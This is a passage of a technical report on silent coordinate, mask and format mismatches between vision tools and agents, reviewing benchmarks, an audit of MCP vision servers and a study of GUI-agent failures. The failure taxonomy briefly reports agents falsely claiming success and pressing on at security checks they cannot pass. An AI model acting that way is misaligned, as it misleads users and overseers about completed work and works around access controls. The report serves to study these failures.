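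All six rectangles lie inside the image, though one touches the top edge and another the bottom. Like the misread box in the street photograph, they would pass checks on range and edge order. But researchers commonly count a detection as correct only if its IoU is at least 0.5, and all six are well below that.

Fixing one of two faults can make the result worse. The segmenter in the example has both the scale and the axis order wrong, and its IoU is 0.19. Correcting only the scale raises the IoU to 0.33, but correcting only the axis order lowers it to 0.03. A programmer who kept only the changes that raised the IoU would therefore undo the axis-order fix, even though it is correct.

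The two readings with an IoU of 0.33 would also have different effects. Swapping the axes gives a box that covers the top half of the car's box and an equal area of street to its right, so the segmenter might return half a car. Treating a corner as a size gives a box that surrounds the whole car and adds background twice the area of the car's box. A good segmenter might still pick out the car, in which case the user would get the right answer but the misread box would be harder to detect.

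The damage from a misreading also depends on where the object is. On a normalised scale, swapping the axes reflects a box across the diagonal from top left to bottom right. A box that runs from 250 to 750 on both axes is unchanged by this. People often photograph things in the middle of the frame, so a developer who tests a few such pictures could easily conclude that the pipeline works.

### Asking a model for a different format

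*FindIt* tested whether telling a model which format to use would prevent these problems, and for most models it did not.

In the benchmark, models were prompted to find objects in photographs from Pascal VOC, a dataset with 20 object classes, and the requested box format varied between prompts. Each set of answers received two scores, format adherence and F1. Format adherence is the share of responses that a program can parse in the requested format. F1, on a scale from 0 to 100, combines the share of predicted boxes that are correct with the share of real objects that the model found. A box counts as correct if its IoU is 0.5 or more.

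These are the results for three models when the prompt asked for JSON and one class of object. Each cell gives format adherence, then F1.

| Format requested | Qwen3-VL | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two corners, x first | 96%, 74.6 | 80%, 5.9 | 100%, 37.6 |
| Two corners, y first | 96%, 12.2 | 80%, 76.1 | 100%, 37.5 |
| Corner plus size | 98%, 17.2 | 85%, 5.8 | 100%, 40.4 |
| Centre plus size | 96%, 0.0 | 75%, 2.2 | 100%, 38.8 |
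| All four corners | 0%, 0.0 | 0%, 0.0 | 70%, 11.4 |

Another table in the paper lists Gemini's score for y-first corners as 81.1, but that entry seems to be copied from the result for prompts with no format.

The clearest case is Qwen3-VL's results when the prompt asked for each box as a centre and a size. The program could parse 96% of the answers, yet none of the boxes was correct. Reading the same answers as corners raised F1 to 75.4. The model had found the objects but had written the boxes in its usual corner format.

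The score was exactly zero because the program centres its rectangle on the object's top left corner. The object can then overlap only the lower right quarter of that rectangle, so the IoU cannot exceed 0.25, however well the model located the object. Reading two corners as a corner plus a size can leave more overlap, because the rectangle starts in the right place and is only slightly too large if the object is near the top left of the image. This may be how Qwen3-VL still got 17.2 in that format.

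When asked for all four corners, which takes eight numbers, Qwen3-VL generally returned four. The parser rejected these answers, so a developer would have noticed the problem at once. The other formats all have four numbers, so a model can return a different format from the one requested without causing an error.

Explaining the format helped only a little. Adding a definition of the centre, width and height to the prompt raised Qwen3.5's F1 in plain-text output from 0 to 20.2 when the model reasoned before answering, and Gemma 4's from 5.6 to 10.3. The other open models stayed at zero.

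GPT-5.4 was the exception, with an F1 that stayed between about 32 and 42 in the four main corner formats, in both text and JSON. It evidently adapted its coordinates to the requested format, but Qwen3-VL and Gemini scored about twice as high in their preferred formats. A developer choosing between them would have to weigh accuracy against adherence to the requested format.

In a harder task, where models had to find a particular object from a reference picture, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched the axis order from one query to the next, so no single rule worked for interpreting all its answers. It scored 0.0 on both sets of high-resolution scenes. The switching may not fully explain these scores, since GPT-5.4 scored at most 0.3 on the same scenes.

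The format test used only 50 queries per combination for open models and 20 for proprietary ones, so differences of a few points mean little, though a difference between 0 and 75 is large enough to be meaningful. The models tested are also no longer the newest, and Gemini 3.8 Flash may follow instructions that Gemini 2.5 Flash ignored.

*FindIt* is closer to the orbiter's case than the street photograph is, because the prompt specifies the format, as the interface specification did for the thruster file. But the model returns well-formed numbers in a different convention, as SM_FORCES did, and the parser accepts them.

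### Four ways to store a mask

Masks have more forms than boxes, and each form needs its own rule for interpretation.

**Binary arrays** of zeros and ones, as in the street photograph, are the simplest form of mask, but code must still index the row before the column. In Roboflow's library, a box lists x1 before y1, while the mask value at the box's top left corner is at `[y1, x1]`.

**Run-length codes** save space by counting pixels instead of listing them. For an image of three by three pixels, the code `[3, 3, 3]` stands for three pixels of one value, three of the other and three of the original value again. To decode it, a program must know whether to count down the columns or along the rows, and which value comes first:

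```
Down columns,      Along rows,        Down columns,
0 first            0 first            1 first

0 1 0              0 0 0              1 0 1
0 1 0              1 1 1              1 0 1
0 1 0              0 0 0              1 0 1
```

The counts add up to nine in all three cases, so a check that the code fits the image would accept any of them. The tools for COCO, a widely used dataset of labelled photographs, count down the columns and start with 0. Arrays in NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical work, run along the rows by default. On a larger image that isn't square, decoding in the wrong direction usually breaks the object into stripes, which a person would notice immediately but a program that checks only the size and the values would miss.

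**Polygons** list the points of an outline. Gemini's current format returns one with each box, and in this example the car is a plain rectangle to keep the numbers short:

```json
{
  "label": "car",
  "box_2d": [250, 250, 750, 500],
  "mask": [[250, 250], [500, 250], [500, 750], [250, 750]]
}
```

The car's right edge is at 500 on the horizontal scale. That number comes last in the box, which lists y before x, but first in the polygon's second and third points, which list x before y. A program that applies one axis order to the whole record will get either the box or the mask wrong.

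**Label maps** give each pixel a class number, so one array can cover the whole scene. The numbers are arbitrary. The number 7 means car in Pascal VOC but traffic sign in the training labels of Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, and 0 means background in Pascal VOC but road in Cityscapes. An editor that treats every non-zero pixel as part of the object would recolour everything in the scene with a class number above 0.

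A probability map looks like a binary mask but has intermediate values. An earlier version of Google's *Image understanding*, whose samples refer to an interface revision of May 20, 2026, describes Gemini's masks as PNG images with probabilities from 0 to 255. A program must choose a threshold to turn such a map into a binary mask. If it accepts every value above 0, it includes pixels with a very low probability of belonging to the object. If it accepts only values equal to 1, as in a binary mask, it selects almost no pixels.

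That version of the guide contradicted itself, because its code samples declared the same field as a polygon with x first. The current version gives a polygon in both places. A type check could have caught the mismatch, since a PNG arrives as a string and a polygon as a list, but it cannot distinguish a polygon with x first from one with y first.

### Which pixels the editor changes

Editing tools disagree about a mask's polarity, the rule for which value means "edit".

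In Diffusers, an open-source image-generation library from Hugging Face, white pixels in an inpainting mask mark the area to repaint and black pixels mark the area to keep. OpenAI's image-editing interface instead uses fully transparent pixels to mark the area to edit.

| Tool | Edit | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusers | white | black |
| OpenAI's image-editing interface | transparent | opaque |

Image formats store transparency in a separate channel, called alpha, where 0 is transparent and the maximum value is opaque. OpenAI's interface edits the pixels with low alpha values, whereas Diffusers edits the pixels with high mask values. If a mask has 1 for the car and 0 for everything else, Diffusers will edit the car once a program scales the mask to black and white. If a bridging script (code outside the declared tools that converts one tool's output for another) copies the scaled mask into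 the alpha channel for OpenAI's interface, the car becomes opaque and the rest of the street transparent, so the editor preserves the car and repaints the street.

If the object fills 20% of the image, reversing the mask's polarity edits the other 80%. The intended and actual areas share no pixels, so their IoU is 0. This can happen even when the mask is perfect, and a more accurate segmenter would only make the boundary of the wrong edit more precise.

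A size limit, such as rejecting any mask that edits more than half the image, would catch this for the car but could also reject correct masks. When someone asks for a new background behind a person, the correct mask may well cover 80% of the image. Whether 80% is plausible depends on the request, which the mask does not contain.

### When a saliency map passes for an object mask

A reversed mask still outlines the right object, but a saliency map may highlight a different one. A saliency map scores each pixel by how strongly it attracts attention, so it depends on colour, contrast and position, not on the word "car" in the user's request.

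A program can mistake a saliency map for an object mask, even before a threshold reduces the map to zeros and ones. The saliency map's values may run from 0 to 255, as in the probability maps that Google described, or from 0 to 1. In a probability map, a value of 200 out of 255 means that the model assigns the pixel about a 78% probability of belonging to the object, while in a saliency map it means that the pixel stands out. A range check can't distinguish the two maps because 200 is valid in both.

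The two kinds of map also often agree. In a picture of a single red car on an empty road, the car is both the object the user named and the region that draws the eye. A developer who tested the pipeline on such pictures would see good results and might measure a high IoU. In the street photograph, the same pipeline would recolour the cyclist in the yellow jacket, even though the saliency tool had worked correctly.

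Confusing roles can do harm even when the shapes are similar. "A mask of the car" could mean a mask for removing the car or one for painting it blue. The removal mask should probably include the car's shadow and reflection, since a shadow with no car looks odd. The painting mask should leave them out, so using either mask for the other task would give the wrong result.

### Scale, order and role errors

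The orbiter's error could be corrected by multiplying every impulse in the file by 4.45. Errors in boxes and masks take several forms, and a program would need more information to undo some than others.

| Error | Relation between the two readings | What a program needs to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale: pixels from a resized copy | a constant factor on each axis | the size of both images |
| Order: axes swapped | the same numbers in a different arrangement | the axis order |
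| Role: saliency map used as object mask | none that holds from image to image | the photograph and the right tool |

A scale error is the closest match to the orbiter's unit mismatch, and *FindIt* describes a case with a similar factor. Its high-resolution scenes are typically 8192 pixels wide, and the benchmark reduces them to 4096 before sending them to the proprietary models. OpenAI's service reduces them again, to about 2048, and GPT-5.4 gives its coordinates in that smaller space. A program that read them as coordinates in the original scene would place every edge at a quarter of its true distance from the top left corner. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which works on a copy about 1568 pixels wide, the factor would be about 5.2. The benchmark corrects for these reductions using documentation, because the providers do not report them through their interfaces.

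Even here the match is imperfect, because the factor depends on the image's size. If a program reads thousandths as pixels, the error is a factor of 1.92 across and 1.08 down in a 1920 by 1080 photograph, while a 1000 by 1000 photograph has no error. A pipeline attached to one fixed camera would have a constant factor, like the orbiter's. If the pipeline accepts users' uploads, the factor would vary, and an engineer comparing a few bad boxes might see no pattern.

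A box can also miss its target without a mismatch in conventions. Alibaba Cloud warns that boxes from Qwen2.5-VL may drift when images are smaller than 480 by 480 pixels or larger than 2560 by 2560. Preprocessing also shrinks large images the most, so an engineer could mistake a scale error for model inaccuracy.

An order error does not multiply every value by the same factor. In the worked example, the receiver that rescaled the box but swapped its axes put the right edge at 1440 instead of 960, which is 1.5 times the correct value, and the bottom edge at 540 instead of 810, which is two-thirds of it. The left and top edges were correct. These ratios change with every box, so there is no constant like 4.45 to find. However, the swap loses no information, and putting the numbers back in the right order recovers the box exactly.

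A few errors fit between these classes. Cropping adds a fixed offset instead of a factor, and a program can reverse it if it has the crop's starting coordinates. One subtraction per axis repairs a corner misread as a size. Reversed polarity is an error about purpose, but it behaves like an order error because the mask still contains the information the editor needs. A program can undo it by subtracting each value in a binary mask from 1.

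A role error, such as using a saliency map as the mask of a requested object, has no conversion factor. If the map outlines a cyclist and the task requires the outline of a car, no multiplication or rearrangement will convert one into the other. A program that detects this error must run a different tool on the original photograph.

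## Measured failures in vision tools and screen-operating agents

The misread boxes from Gemini and Qwen came from worked arithmetic and benchmark prompts, so they don't show how often tools in published software misread each other's output. The audit of vision servers by Tiwari and colleagues addresses that question directly, but many of its figures fail when checked. A later study of agents that operate computer screens has sounder methods, though only a small part of it concerns misread values.

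### How the audit chose and tested its servers

For their September 2025 audit, Tiwari and colleagues at Adobe Research started with 13,942 publicly registered MCP servers. They searched for vision servers by schema contents, input and output types, and tool names, then reviewed the results by hand, using some judgement in borderline cases such as tools with very little visual input. This left 91 servers, fewer than 1% of the collection.

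The team then annotated each server on nine "axes of compositional fidelity", roughly meaning how well its tools work with others. The paper does not list the axes, but it sorts the servers by how they combine tools: 37% run them in a fixed sequence, 29% look up a suitable tool by its description, 21% build the sequence as they go, and 13% divide the work among several agents.

The team also wrote validators and ran them in a test environment. Three of these concern boxes and masks:

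- The schema-format validator looks for tools whose formats do not match.
- The coordinate-convention validator looks for missing or inconsistent spatial references.
- The mask–image validator looks for masks whose dimensions or channels do not fit the image.

Each validator returns a yes or no, with a record of any failure. The paper does not describe their inputs, so the results are hard to interpret.

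### Mask formats, output checks and bridging scripts

Segmentation tools on these servers returned masks in five incompatible formats: run-length codes, polygons, label maps, links to mask files, and arrays encoded as base64 text. Bounding boxes came in all three usual layouts.

Much of this variety would cause visible failures. A schema that asks only for a string accepts either a link or a base64 array, but a program that tries to decode a link as an array will almost certainly stop with an error. The three box formats are more dangerous because each has four numbers, so a program can mistake one format for another without raising an error.

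According to Tiwari and colleagues, systems often fail silently when tools disagree about channel order, resolution or coordinates. Only 8 of the 91 servers checked a tool's output after the tool had run, and the paper does not report whether those eight tested anything beyond fields and types.

In 41% of deployments, the team found undocumented bridging scripts that resized images, converted units or changed formats. In AgentOrchestra, a system of cooperating agents, one such script connected a segmenter to a tool that estimates how a robot could handle an object. The script renumbered the objects and normalised the bounding boxes.

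Developers write a bridging script when they notice that two tools disagree, and the script may well be correct. The 41% therefore measures how often developers had to reconcile tools, not how often the results were wrong. But if a tool's convention later changes, as Qwen's did between versions, an undocumented script will keep applying the old conversion.

The audit claims that over 60% of the failures between tools came from outputs that were schema-valid but had the wrong meaning for the receiver. If so, most failures in vision pipelines would resemble the orbiter's. But the paper has no table supporting this figure, and it does not report how many failures there were, how the team classified them, or whether they came from the annotation, the validators or the case studies. The claim appears in an argument for new schema fields that would record a value's role and coordinate system.

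### The case studies

The audit examines five systems more closely, using logs, schemas and samples of 100 to 150 calls each. The failures in two of them have little to do with misread values. ParaView-MCP, which draws scientific plots, produced textures in a nested format that other visualisation tools could not parse, so the failure was visible. In Blender-RCP, which builds 3D scenes, 22 of 97 multi-step jobs ran into outdated references or conflicts in stored data.

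The traffic case combines SUMO, a traffic simulator, with the object detector YOLOv5 to estimate how vehicles move in a simulated scene. The tools used different coordinates, and neither declared its convention. SUMO's boxes were in screen pixels, while YOLOv5 used fractions of the source image. Of 134 pairs of calls, 27.6% had conflicting positions or mismatched axes.

That rate is oddly low. If a program read fractions as pixels, every box would shrink to a speck in the top left corner, and nearly all the pairs would fail. Some code was probably already converting the boxes and getting only some of them wrong, for example when the screen and the source image had different proportions. The audit's definition of a misalignment does not settle this, because it refers to boxes that do not overlap but adds a threshold of 15% of the box's area, which should make no difference without any overlap.

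In the radiology system, called FHIR-MCP in the audit, one tool outlined regions in medical scans and another wrote captions for a report. The audit found undocumented discrepancies in pixel spacing, the real distance between neighbouring pixels. These led to scale mismatches in 14.9% of 108 captions and caused false diagnoses and missed findings. A lesion 40 pixels wide, for example, measures 20 millimetres at a spacing of 0.5 millimetres but 40 millimetres at a spacing of 1 millimetre. This is the audit's closest match to the orbiter, because in both cases a wrong factor turned one plausible measurement into another.

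ALITA is a general-purpose agent that generates its tools' schemas while it runs. Tiwari and colleagues found malformed responses in 18.4% of 143 tool chains. Their definition of "malformed" includes broken JSON and missing fields, which a schema check would catch, as well as valid fields with incompatible meanings, which is the kind of error that matters here. They do not count these errors separately, so 18.4% is only an upper limit on the share of chains with incompatible meanings.

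### Incidents that the cited papers do not describe

The evidence behind the radiology case is hard to trace. The audit elsewhere cites *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support and EHR Insights through LLMs* (Ehtesham, Singh and Kumar, 2025), which describes a similarly named system, MCP-FHIR. That system summarises text from health records, and the paper mentions imaging viewers only as a possible addition. The paper's test data came from synthetic patients, while the audit reports checking the radiology errors against radiologists' notes. The audit may have examined a different system. If so, it cites no paper about that system, since the two works it cites for the radiology case date from 2021 and 2023, before MCP existed.

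The audit describes another incident that would be an excellent example if it had better support. In SPORT, a multimodal agent, a depth estimator reportedly returned an image with a left-handed coordinate origin. A segmenter misread it, and the overlays ended up in the wrong places. The audit cites Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), *Iterative Tool Usage Exploration for Multimodal Agents via Step-wise Preference Tuning*, which presents a method for training agents to use tools. The paper mentions no depth estimator, no MCP and no such incident. The auditors may have seen the error in their own tests, but they do not say so.

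Li and colleagues tested agents on GTA, a benchmark of 229 tasks with images. One agent, running on GPT-4o-mini, wrote code that ran without errors every time, but only 57.69% of its answers were correct. The wrong answers may come from poor tool choices and invented facts as well as misread outputs, so the gap doesn't show how often the agent misread outputs. It does show that an error-free run is weak evidence of a correct answer.

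### Checking the audit's percentages

The audit's figures are also inconsistent. One table lists undeclared coordinate conventions in 87% of servers, but its caption gives 24.6%. The same table gives 62% for diverging schema formats, while the caption gives 78.0% for schema misalignments.

Each pair of figures might describe two different measurements, although the paper elsewhere attributes the 62% and 87% to the validators too. Perhaps 87% of servers did not declare a convention, but the validator found a coordinate error in only 24.6%. That would be plausible, since two tools can share a convention without declaring it. The annotators may also have seen diverging formats in 62% of servers while the validator flagged 78.0%. The paper also uses 78.0% for schema "drift", "misalignment" and "under-specification", as if these were the same.

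Some of the audit's figures are impossible as stated. If each of 91 servers either passes or fails a test, the failure rate must be a whole number divided by 91. The table shows the results of this check for the audit's main rates and case studies.

| Finding | Reported rate | Nearest possible rates | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema misalignment | 78.0% of 91 | 71 servers: 78.0% | yes |
| Coordinate errors | 24.6% of 91 | 22: 24.2%; 23: 25.3% | no |
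| Mask–image mismatch | 17.3% of 91 | 15: 16.5%; 16: 17.6% | no |
| SUMO and YOLO | 27.6% of 134 | 37 pairs: 27.6% | yes |
| Radiology captions | 14.9% of 108 | 16: 14.8%; 17: 15.7% | no |
| ALITA | 18.4% of 143 | 26: 18.2%; 27: 18.9% | no |

The radiology figure could be a rounding slip. The paper's 95% confidence intervals for the 24.6% and 17.3% match, to two decimal places, those given by a standard formula, the Wilson interval, for a sample of 91. This suggests that the percentages are shares of the servers rather than of something else, such as test runs, though another table in the paper gives the same rates with different intervals. The output check figures have a smaller mismatch. If 8 servers had the checks, 83 did not, which is 91%, but the paper gives 89%.

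The size of the vision sample is also uncertain. The abstract describes 91 vision-centric servers, but the introduction says that the team analysed 91 servers and identified 46 as vision or multimodal deployments. The paper refers readers to its second section for the selection method, but that section contains only background and definitions. The 46 may have come from the security tests, which reportedly covered 47 servers but have confidence intervals that fit a sample of 46, though this is a guess. If only 46 servers dealt with images, the rates for boxes and masks would need recalculating.

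Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often people labeling the same items independently choose the same label, so it is unclear whether another team would have classified the servers the same way. They also warn that other definitions could produce different rates.

A later version of the audit, *Model Context Protocol for Vision Agents*, appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. It does not explain the discrepancies, and its abstract repeats the 91 servers, the 78.0% and the 24.6%. In the September version, the team promised to release the validators on GitHub. Another NeurIPS abstract for the paper omits that promise, and the team does not seem to have published any code or data since.

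The audit still usefully describes public vision servers in mid-2025. The mask and box formats it reports match the documentation from model providers and software libraries. The eight servers with output checks are a simple count, and the 41% for bridging scripts corresponds to 37 of 91 servers. These figures support the modest conclusion that tools often used different formats and few servers checked their outputs. The 24.6% and "over 60%" figures are too poorly supported to estimate how often tools misread each other's outputs.

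The audit's sample is also small by current standards. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) collected 1,328,233 tool specifications from 17 marketplaces. It studied what the tools do and how much they duplicate one another, so it does not replace the audit's findings on coordinates.

### 335 failures in agents that operate screens

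Some agents use ordinary software through its graphical user interface (GUI), much as a person would. The agent examines a screenshot or a list of on-screen items and decides what to do. A tool then clicks, types or scrolls. As in a vision pipeline, one component may calculate coordinates that another uses.

In *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 40 open-source applications of this kind: 16 for the web, 17 for desktop computers and 7 for phones. Fifteen of them relied mainly on a vision-language model to work out screen positions directly from a screenshot. The researchers built their collection of failures, MALVA, in four steps.

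1. They gathered about 2,000 issue reports from the applications' GitHub pages. Keyword filters, GPT-4o and a manual review reduced these to 208 candidates.
2. They confirmed 99 defects. For closed reports, they relied on developers' discussions and fixes. For open ones, they designed 62 tasks and ran each 20 times.
3. They looked for each of the 99 mistakes in the other 39 applications, and counted every case they could reproduce. This brought the total to 335.
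4. Three of them independently sorted the failures into 11 categories. They agreed on 95% at first, and a fourth team member helped resolve the rest.

This is much stronger evidence than the audit's. The team reproduced failures or traced them to fixes, measured agreement among its members, and published the collection. Still, 236 of the 335 failures, or about 70%, came from the search for known mistakes in other applications, so the totals depend partly on which mistakes the team had already found. The totals also do not measure the chance that any particular task will fail.

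Incorrect behaviour appeared in 290 of the failures (86.6%), but not all of these were silent, because an agent may do something wrong and then crash. In 119 failures, about 36% of the total, the agent behaved wrongly without a fail-stop signal such as a crash or an exception. Some of these would still be obvious to a person at the screen. For instance, one agent kept opening a menu, taking a screenshot that closed it, and opening it again.

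The search was also biased in the other direction, because it began with problems people had reported, and people don't report errors they don't notice. If a wrong click changed a setting and the user didn't notice, the failure could enter the collection only if it matched a mistake reported elsewhere. The true share of silent failures may therefore be higher than 36%.

### Target grounding and parameter semantics

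Two of the 11 categories are closely related to misread values. A target grounding error occurs when a tool connects the intended target to the wrong element, coordinate or region. Shao and colleagues found this error in 15 applications, averaging 2.60 cases each, or about 39 in total.

UI-TARS-desktop, an agent from ByteDance, provides an example in which two components treated the same number differently. Its JavaScript code rounded halves up, while its Python code rounded them to the nearest even number. Suppose a button runs from 200 to 401 pixels across. Its centre is at 300.5, and the two programs round it as follows:

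```
JavaScript:   300.5 → 301
Python:       300.5 → 300
```

This mismatch in conventions makes a difference of at most one pixel, and only for exact halves, so a click would rarely miss a button because of it.

The category's other examples have different causes. LaVague, a web agent, applied too strict a rule when it rejected a button because something covered its centre, even though other parts of the button were clickable. Another agent, computer_use_ootb, misidentified what was on the screen when it confused taskbar icons with the icons that launch a browser. Neither case involved a correct coordinate that another program misread.

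In a parameter semantics error, a tool call satisfies the schema, but software between the model and the tool changes what an argument means or fails to fill it in. The study reports this error in 10 applications, with an average of 1.70 cases each (about 17 in total). In autoMate, a desktop automation program, the agent asked to scroll by 200 pixels, but an adapter silently replaced this with the system's value of 500, so the page scrolled too far. Both numbers are plausible distances, so a range check would probably accept the 500.

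The wrong value gets through much as it did in the orbiter's failure, but the scroll adapter discarded the requested distance instead of giving it in the wrong unit. The agent would apparently have got 500 pixels whether it asked for 100 or 400, so no conversion factor could recover the request.

Other examples in this category are less like the orbiter's case. One web agent submitted a placeholder instead of the text of a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs. In pywinassistant, an adapter expanded a short search query into irrelevant text. Both values were valid strings, but unlike the orbiter's data, neither was correct under another convention.

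Together, the two categories contain about 56 failures, or 17% of the collection. Only some of these are misread conventions, and the paper does not count them separately. The count of 17 parameter errors is also slightly uncertain because the paper's totals conflict. The paper reports 82 failures in the execution phase. It also states that four categories make up 63.0% of all failures, which implies about 60 schema mismatches. Subtracting these and the 17 parameter errors from 82 leaves only 5 failures for missing preconditions, but the paper reports missing preconditions in 13 applications. Shao and colleagues have published the data, so others can recount the cases.

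### How the other categories compare

The table lists all 11 categories and the share of applications that had each one. The last column compares each category with the failure this report examines, in which a receiver misreads a valid value.

| Category | Applications | What goes wrong | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation hallucination | 33% | The agent reports false success or acts on a missing target | no |
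| Target grounding error | 38% | A tool ties the target to the wrong place | some cases |
| State exposure gap | 18% | A tool omits or misstates part of the screen's state | a few cases |
| Progress check failure | 65% | The agent repeats an action that does not help | no |
| Escalation boundary failure | 5% | The agent continues at a security check it cannot pass | no |
| Context budget overflow | 48% | Tool output exceeds the model's input limit | no |
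| Tool schema mismatch | 63% | A call breaks the schema or the parser's rules | no |
| Parameter semantics error | 25% | An adapter alters an argument or leaves it unfilled | partial |
| Missing execution preconditions | 33% | A tool acts before its target is ready | no |
| Temporal feedback mismatch | 20% | A tool reports success before the screen updates | no |
| Lifecycle propagation failure | 58% | The agent mishandles the closing or failure of a session | no |

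Tool schema mismatches are nearly the opposite of the orbiter's error. In one case, pywinassistant crashed on the text `x=331 y=79` because its parser required a comma, though the coordinates may have been correct.

Outdated screenshots are a less obvious cause of errors. An agent framework called cua reported that a key press had succeeded before the operating system finished redrawing the screen, so the next screenshot showed the old state. Coordinates from that screenshot might miss their target, as they would after a crop, but here the components agreed on how to read the coordinates and the screen had changed. If a menu has since opened or closed, subtracting an offset won't correct the coordinates, and the agent has to wait and take another screenshot.

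A click can also fail when its coordinates are correct and current. UI-TARS-desktop was trying to send a WhatsApp message while its own transparent status window was on top of the desktop. The agent clicked at the position of the send button, but the operating system passed the click to the status window, so the message never went out. Shao and colleagues call this a state exposure gap, because the screenshot showed the button but not which window would receive the click.

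The same category contains the study's closest parallel to the orbiter. Clevrr-Computer, a desktop agent, has a tool that always reports the screen as 1920 by 1080 pixels, whatever its actual size. On a display of 2560 by 1440, the centre is at (1280, 720), but a model that relied on the reported size would place it at (960, 540). A click there would land 320 pixels too far left and 180 too high. On that display, both coordinates of every click would be too small by a factor of 1.33, an error as constant as the orbiter's factor of 4.45. A developer whose screen was 1920 by 1080 would never see the error.

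## Interfaces agreed in advance and tools chosen at run time

Clevrr-Computer's developers could correct the screen size by editing one program, because the agent and its tool belong to the same project. Many agents call tools that other people write and run, and the language model may choose those tools during a task. This is the largest structural difference from Mars Climate Orbiter, where both sides knew before launch which two programs were involved.

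The orbiter's interface had a working example in Mars Global Surveyor, which JPL was already flying. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the interface specification covered data for existing programs. Noel Hinners of Lockheed Martin said in the Los Angeles Times that data exchanges for Global Surveyor had used only the metric system. The thruster file had one sender, one receiver and a written unit, and people had nine months during the flight to compare it with other evidence.

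The Mars Climate Orbiter's interface agreement did not prevent the unit error, but it established which program was wrong. Without such an agreement, a detector may return coordinates in thousandths of the image size while a segmenter expects pixels. Each tool may match its own documentation, so neither developer has a reason to change anything.

Choosing tools at run time also makes testing harder. An agent with access to ten detectors and ten segmenters can form 100 pairs, and the developer of one detector may not know that any of the segmenters exist. Some agents have less freedom. In the audit by Tiwari and colleagues, 37% of the vision servers ran their tools in a fixed sequence, which someone could test in advance, much as JPL could have tested the thruster file.

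### How an agent finds and calls a tool

The current MCP specification is dated July 28, 2026, and the project plans to release the next version on March 30, 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026). Under the current version, an agent uses a tool in four steps.

1. **Listing.** The client asks a server for its tools with a `tools/list` request. Each entry in the reply gives the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema. It may also include an output schema.
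2. **Choosing.** The Model Context Protocol specification calls tools "model-controlled", which means that the language model can find and call them based on its own understanding of the request. Tool names are unique only within a server. If two servers each offer a tool called `segment`, the client should tell them apart, for instance by adding a prefix. The prefix does not show which of them uses pixels.
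3. **Calling.** The client sends the arguments, and the server must validate them. If a value is out of range, the server can return an error that helps the model correct the call.
4. **Returning the result.** The server replies with text, images, links or structured data. An output schema, if the tool has one, covers only the structured data.

The specification also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, and that clients show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. But someone who sees `[250, 250, 750, 500]` in a confirmation window cannot tell what scale the numbers use.

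According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July version now lets input and output schemas use any keyword in JSON Schema 2020-12, including those for conditions. A detector's schema could, for example, limit coordinates to 1000 whenever another field gives the scale as thousandths. But MCP does not require a tool to declare its units, origin, axis order, image version or role.

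Structured data can even carry less meaning than plain text, as the results from the specification's two weather tools show:

```
Text result:         Temperature: 72°F
Structured result:   "temperature": 22.5
```

The structured result is easier for a program to check, but it leaves out the unit. The specification recommends that servers also send structured results as text, but the text in its example copies the same JSON, so it also lacks the unit. If a client shows the model only a tool's input schema, the model can only infer the unit from the number or the tool's general description.

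### When the tool list changes

A client may keep a copy of the tool list instead of requesting it before every task. The server's reply includes a suggested lifetime for the copy, which is five minutes in the specification's example. Servers that support change notices should send one when the list changes, but only to clients that have subscribed. The notice in the example indicates only that the list has changed, and the client then requests it again.

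This helps if a tool appears or disappears. But an operator can replace the model behind a detector without changing the tool's name, description or schemas. The list then stays the same, so nothing prompts the server to send a notice, and a client that requests the list again gets the same text. The specification is unclear on whether an edited description counts as a change to the list.

A version number is little help in choosing a coordinate conversion at run time. Servers should include their name and version in every result, but Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that the protocol does not verify them. They are for display, logging and debugging, and clients should not change their own behaviour based on them. A client that switched to a new coordinate conversion when the version number rose would go against this advice, though an engineer could still find the number in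 a log after something had gone wrong.

MCP's policy requires at least twelve months' notice before a protocol feature is removed. The policy doesn't cover the tools that use the protocol, so the operator of a detector can change its coordinate format without notice.

Agents may soon learn about tools even later in a task. The November roadmap from Model Context Protocol (2026) includes "progressive discovery", in which clients learn about a server's tools as they need them instead of loading the full list at the start.

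### Trusting a tool's account of itself

Tools can also have annotations, which are optional labels describing their behaviour. Four of them are yes-or-no values for whether the tool only reads data, might destroy something, can safely be called again, and deals with outside systems. None concerns units or coordinates. Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and the same caution applies to descriptions of tool behaviour in general, according to an overview from Model Context Protocol.

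The description may be the only place where a tool's convention appears. The client must therefore either rely on a description from an unknown party or ignore it and leave the agent to guess the convention.

In a March post on annotations, Model Context Protocol (2026) distinguishes hints from contracts. A hint is useful even if some servers get it wrong, but a contract has value only if it is true. By this test, a coordinate convention is a contract. A false label for the convention is worse than none, since it can lead a client to convert a box that was already right. The orbiter's interface specification was also a contract, and the navigators wrongly assumed that SM_FORCES followed it.

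### New conventions under an unchanged schema

A convention can change while the schema stays the same, as it did when Alibaba's Qwen models switched from pixels to a relative scale. A schema that requires four whole numbers accepts coordinates in either form.

Take a photograph 1120 pixels wide and 840 high. Both sides are multiples of 28 pixels, so Qwen2.5-VL should not need to scale it.

```
                          left   top   right   bottom
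True corners, in pixels    560   420     840      630
Qwen2.5-VL                 560   420     840      630
Qwen3-VL                   500   500     749      749
```

If the operator switches to Qwen3-VL while the segmenter still expects pixels, the IoU falls from 1 to 0.26, but the new box remains inside the photograph.

A model's name may not reveal its convention either. *LookAnything* (2026), a study of models that work out where people are looking, lists five models for robots, including RoboBrain-2.0-7B and MiMo-Embodied-7B, that use pixels because their developers built them on Qwen2.5. A later version built on Qwen3 might well use the relative scale, and its name wouldn't show the change.

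Sometimes the coordinate convention depends on the prompt. *CutVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use media-editing software, describes two coordinate modes for Qwen3-VL. In one, the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) presents the screen as 1000 by 1000, and the model gives coordinates from 0 to 999. In the other, it gives them in pixels of the resized screenshot. Editing the prompt could therefore change the convention even if the model and schema stay the same.

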